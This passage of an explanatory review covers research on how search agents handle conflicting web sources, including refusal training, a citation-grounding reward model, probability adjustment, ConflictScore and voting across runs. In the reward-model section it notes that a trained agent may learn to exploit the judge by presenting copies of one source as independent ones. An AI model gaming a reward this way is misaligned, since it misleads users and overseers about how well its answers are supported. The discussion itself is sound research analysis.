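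The test had 736 questions, including 128 that could not be answered from the documents. After training on 862 examples, the models got much better at declining to answer those 128. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of the 128 questions that the model declined. Every model scored 0.43 or lower before training and 0.83 or higher after it, with either a 1,965-word prompt or a 40-word one.

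Training helped the models much less with choosing the right value. The table shows how often they gave the correct answer as their own conclusion on the 487 questions with a single right answer.

| Model | Long prompt, before → after training | Short prompt, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% → 69% | 76% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73% → 75% | 77% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 73% | 71% → 71% |
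| Mistral 7B | 56% → 64% | 70% → 63% |

Three of the four models got their best score in the table from the short prompt, without training. With that prompt, the untrained models almost never declined to answer, which doesn't lower scores on questions that all have an answer. The method therefore mainly stops a model from answering when its pages don't contain the answer, and would probably do little for an agent choosing between two possible answers, such as 258 and 279. It also makes the output about ten times longer than it is after training on answers alone.

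When Mishra and colleagues gave models the correct conflict category, the trained models' score for handling the conflict appropriately rose by only about one point, and most of the untrained models' scores fell. In CONFLICTS, supplying the category had raised scores considerably.

### Rewarding good use of sources

Developers often train search agents with a reward for a correct final answer. An agent can earn that reward while ignoring a conflict or citing three copies of one press release as if they were independent. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 real runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a check of the final answer. In 85 runs (33 percent), the cited pages did not provide independent support, and in another 32 the answer overlooked a conflict.

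The researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers so that training can reinforce the better ones. It applies up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure. An answer's label *y* is the number of the check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is (*y* − 1)/6, so an answer that fails the fourth check by missing a conflict still gets half the maximum reward.

They then used these rewards to train Qwen3 8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied the same checks to 512 answers before and after training.

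| First failed check | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The main claim cites a relevant document | 186 | 20 |
| 2. At least two cited sources support it | 42 | 4 |
| 3. Those sources are independent | 123 | 172 |
| 4. The answer notices any conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5. It attributes each side, or states a consensus accurately | 53 | 123 |
| 6. It weighs authority and date to settle the conflict | 20 | 33 |
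| None | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19 after training, largely because nearly all answers had proper citations. The evidence that the agent got better at recognising conflicts is weaker. Of the answers that reached the fourth check, 39 percent failed it before training and 35 percent afterwards. The two groups contain different questions, so that small improvement is uncertain.

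The reward model learned the checks well. A version with 4 billion parameters gave the right label in 84 percent of 1,160 test cases, up from 38 percent before training. But the reward model's score measures how an answer uses its sources, not whether the answer is true. If every retrieved page is out of date, an answer of 258 with two independent citations can still earn full marks. The documents were also fixed, so the agent couldn't learn to search for a newer page.

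The agent may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When all the support comes from one origin, an honest answer can't score above 3. A higher score means either that the judge made an error or that the agent has learned to present copies as independent sources.

### Choosing with an expected error rate

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) argues that no fixed rule, such as "trust the page" or "trust memory", can work everywhere. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An answer with probability *q* of being right then earns 2*q* − 1 on average, so a system should answer only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right.

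Let π be the share of cases in which the retrieved evidence gives the right answer. The average score of a fixed rule is then

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi) S(0)$$

where *S*(1) is its score when the evidence is right and *S*(0) its score when the evidence is wrong. This is a straight line. In tests with Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the evidence scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong, counted as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Two methods that relied on memory avoided the large losses but scored only 40 and 1 when the evidence was right. A system that knows π can switch between such rules, so it can do at least as well as each of them at every value of π.

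The size of the disagreement between a web page and a model's memory doesn't show which to trust, because it can be equally large whichever is wrong. The AdaCAD method makes a model rely more on the evidence as the disagreement grows. Researchers tested it by giving Llama 3.1 8B wrong evidence on questions the model could answer correctly without help. The model gave wrong answers 70 percent of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20 percent when it simply read the evidence.

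Pham Van and Tran instead estimate a probability for each candidate and adjust it for the expected quality of the evidence:

$$\text{logit}\,P'(a) = \text{logit}\,P(a) + \text{logit}\,\pi - \text{logit}\,\pi_0, \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*P*(*a*) is the estimated probability that an answer *a* from the retrieved evidence is right, and *P′*(*a*) is that probability after adjustment. The estimate comes from training data in which one quarter of the evidence was right (π₀ = 1/4).

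In an invented example, an agent finds 279 on a page in April 2024 but remembers 258. It initially assigns a probability of 0.40 to the page's figure and 0.55 to the remembered one.

| Expected share of bad evidence | 279, from the page | 258, from memory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 258 |
| 75%, as in training | 0.40 | 0.55 | 258 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 279 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 279 |

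A probability of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3. Lowering the expected share of bad evidence from 75 to 50 percent triples the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The choice flips when that share falls below about 62 percent.

In the last two rows the probabilities add up to more than 1 because the formula adjusts only the probability of the page's answer. If that answer is more likely to be right, a conflicting answer from memory should be less likely. Lowering the probability of the remembered answer would not change the choice here.

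To estimate these probabilities, the system prompts the model six times to write short notes from its own knowledge. A fact that recurs in several attempts gets more weight than one that appears once. Small trained models then assign each note a confidence level and score the candidates.

Each question in GRACE, the researchers' own benchmark, comes in four versions, with evidence that is right, missing, wrong, or a mix of right and wrong. With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3 and the best alternative scored 29.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Most of the gain came from the versions with flawed evidence. On the version with only wrong evidence, the system scored 17.9 with Qwen, while the plain reader scored −63.9.

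In a further test that mixed right and wrong evidence in different proportions, the researchers gave the system the true share, which users of a search agent rarely know. They set π to 25 percent on an outside test in which only about 11 percent of the documents were unaltered. With Llama, the system scored −29.1 on that test, better than most alternatives but worse than a method that ignored the documents (−9.5).

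The approach also depends on the model having learned something useful in training. On housing-law questions that Qwen mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. A count that changed after training poses a similar problem, because the model can have learned only the old value. Changing π also can't favour a new page over an old one, because the same rate applies to everything retrieved. An agent choosing between two pages would need separate rates, for example for dated and undated figures, but the study did not test this.

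### Checking a finished answer

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check an answer after the model has written it. Their method splits the answer into single claims and labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. It then calculates two measures:

- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document.
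- ConflictScore-Ratio is the average, over all claims, of

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

where *D*⁺ is the set of supporting documents and *D*⁻ the set of contradicting ones. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Applied by hand to the four space station pages, the measures give these results for four one-claim answers:

| Answer | Supporting | Contradicting | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
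| 258 people have visited | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 279 people have visited | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 258 people had visited as of May 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 279 people had visited as of March 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The page with "over 260" counts as support for 279. Adding a date to the claim removes the conflict, because a count from another year no longer contradicts it. Both dated answers get a perfect score, although only 279 was current in April 2024. The measures show whether an answer acknowledges disagreement, but someone still has to check that it uses the latest figure.

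Liu and colleagues also tested whether the results could help models correct their answers. Four models answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using ten Google results per question. They then answered again after receiving a list of the conflicts in their evidence. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 points from a prompt that only asked them to use the evidence carefully.

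The gain was largest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Among the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other models corrected 37 to 64 percent of their wrong answers. The researchers describe this harm as below 3 percent, but two of the four models changed almost 4 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. With only two options, a model that doubts its answer has one alternative, so correcting a number from an open search would probably be harder.

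The method can also push a model towards a common mistake. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing itself as illegal. Many copies of an old space station count could mislead an agent in the same way, because ConflictScore gives every page equal weight. Rating the pages for trustworthiness beforehand raised one model's accuracy only from 85.03 to 85.19 percent.

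### Voting across runs

A user can also run the agent several times and take the most common answer. Voting helps when the runs make different mistakes. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran three models eight times on each of 150 BrowseComp questions. They compared simple voting, voting weighted by each run's stated confidence, and an "aggregator" agent that can search the runs' logs and write a new answer.

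| Model | One run | Simple vote | Weighted vote | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27% | 33% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40% | 47% | 60% | 63% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 61% | 67% | 71% |

The aggregator added only about 6 percent to the cost of the eight runs. Weighting by confidence worked surprisingly well, since Mehta found that stated confidence was a poor guide to errors. When a run fails to find the answer on BrowseComp, the agent may be able to detect that it is guessing, but it gets no such warning when it reads a stale page.

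*TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) trained a small selector model to pick one of 16 runs by comparing the evidence behind their answers. Average accuracy across three benchmarks was 59.7 percent for a single run, 75.5 percent for a simple vote and 78.6 percent for the selector. Without the links between runs that had read the same documents, the selector's accuracy fell to 72.7 percent, below the simple vote. The selector can only return an answer that one of the runs gave.

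Voting across runs fails when the runs share the cause of their mistakes. In an invented example, an agent always answers with the figure on the top page, and the search tool puts a page with 279 on top 70 percent of the time and a page with 258 on top otherwise. Each run might get its own ranking, or all the runs might happen within an hour and get the same ranking, in which case they would all give the same answer.

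| Number of runs | Majority is right, separate rankings | Majority is right, shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 70% |

When all the runs share a ranking, the old page misleads either all of them or none, so extra votes don't help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

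Partly shared errors also reduce the value of extra runs. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two runs' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are worth about 2.6 independent ones. With a shared ranking, the correlation is 1 and any number of runs is worth one.

Combining answers from different models may not reduce wrong choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. It makes more sense for a search agent to vary the evidence, for instance by searching for the latest count or using a different search provider. Even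 that can fail, as when three providers led an agent to the same wrong number of wins on *The Voice*. The structured notes that cut Zhai and colleagues' variance score by 22 points can't help here either, since a steadier agent may repeat the stale figure more consistently.

Equivalent answers need to be merged before the vote. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents voted on their next action on a website. Their success rate fell from 22.6 percent with one candidate action to 15.1 percent with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

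### The cost of hedging

An agent could avoid some wrong choices by listing every figure it found, but that leaves the user to choose. Cattan and colleagues found that models often did this even when only one answer was right, and that general instructions to be cautious could make the problem worse.

Such instructions also do little to improve answers that should acknowledge a conflict. Liu and colleagues asked three models to write reports from contradictory pages. Detailed rules about hedging and attribution lowered the share of conflicting claims only from 51 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and the share rose from 54 to 56 percent for Qwen3 32B. The researchers suggest that the rules led models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the method may split into two one-sided claims even though the report is balanced.

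A hedge does not reliably indicate a wrong answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged only 25 percent of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11 percent of their right ones. When a question left out a detail, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing.

Training can also make models too cautious. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) examined cases in which such training had made a model's wording match its confidence less well. For two of the three training methods, the match worsened most on questions where the model had high confidence, and one of these two methods made answers less decisive than they should have been.

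A specific caveat, such as "This count is from summer 2025, and new crews have arrived since," is more useful than a vague one because the reader can see why the figure may be wrong and in which direction. "Sources vary" applies equally to a disputed medical question and to an old count left online.

### What an answer should state

When sources conflict, an answer should give the value, its as-of date, the definition behind it, the source, and the reason for rejecting the other candidates. For the space station question in December 2026, that could look like this:

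> NASA's latest exact count is 292 people, with repeat visitors counted once. It comes from an undated NASA image page and probably dates from summer 2025. The total is now probably at least 294, because two more first-time visitors arrived in October 2026. NASA's figures of 279 and 280 are older counts, and the 290 in a November 2025 news report was probably already out of date. The figure of 403 on another page is the number of flights.

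The word "probably" appears only where the evidence is indirect, as it is for the date of NASA's count and for today's total.

These details also make it easier to compare two runs. If one gives "279, as of March 2024" and the other "292, probably as of summer 2025", a reader can see that the figures are from different dates and that the newer one is closer to today's total. Without the dates, the reader would have to look up both sources.

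Most users need only a short version, such as "292 by NASA's latest count, probably from summer 2025, and likely at least 294 now". The rejected figures can go in a note for anyone who has seen a different number. If someone asks when the *Titanic* set sail, "10 April 1912" and a source are enough.
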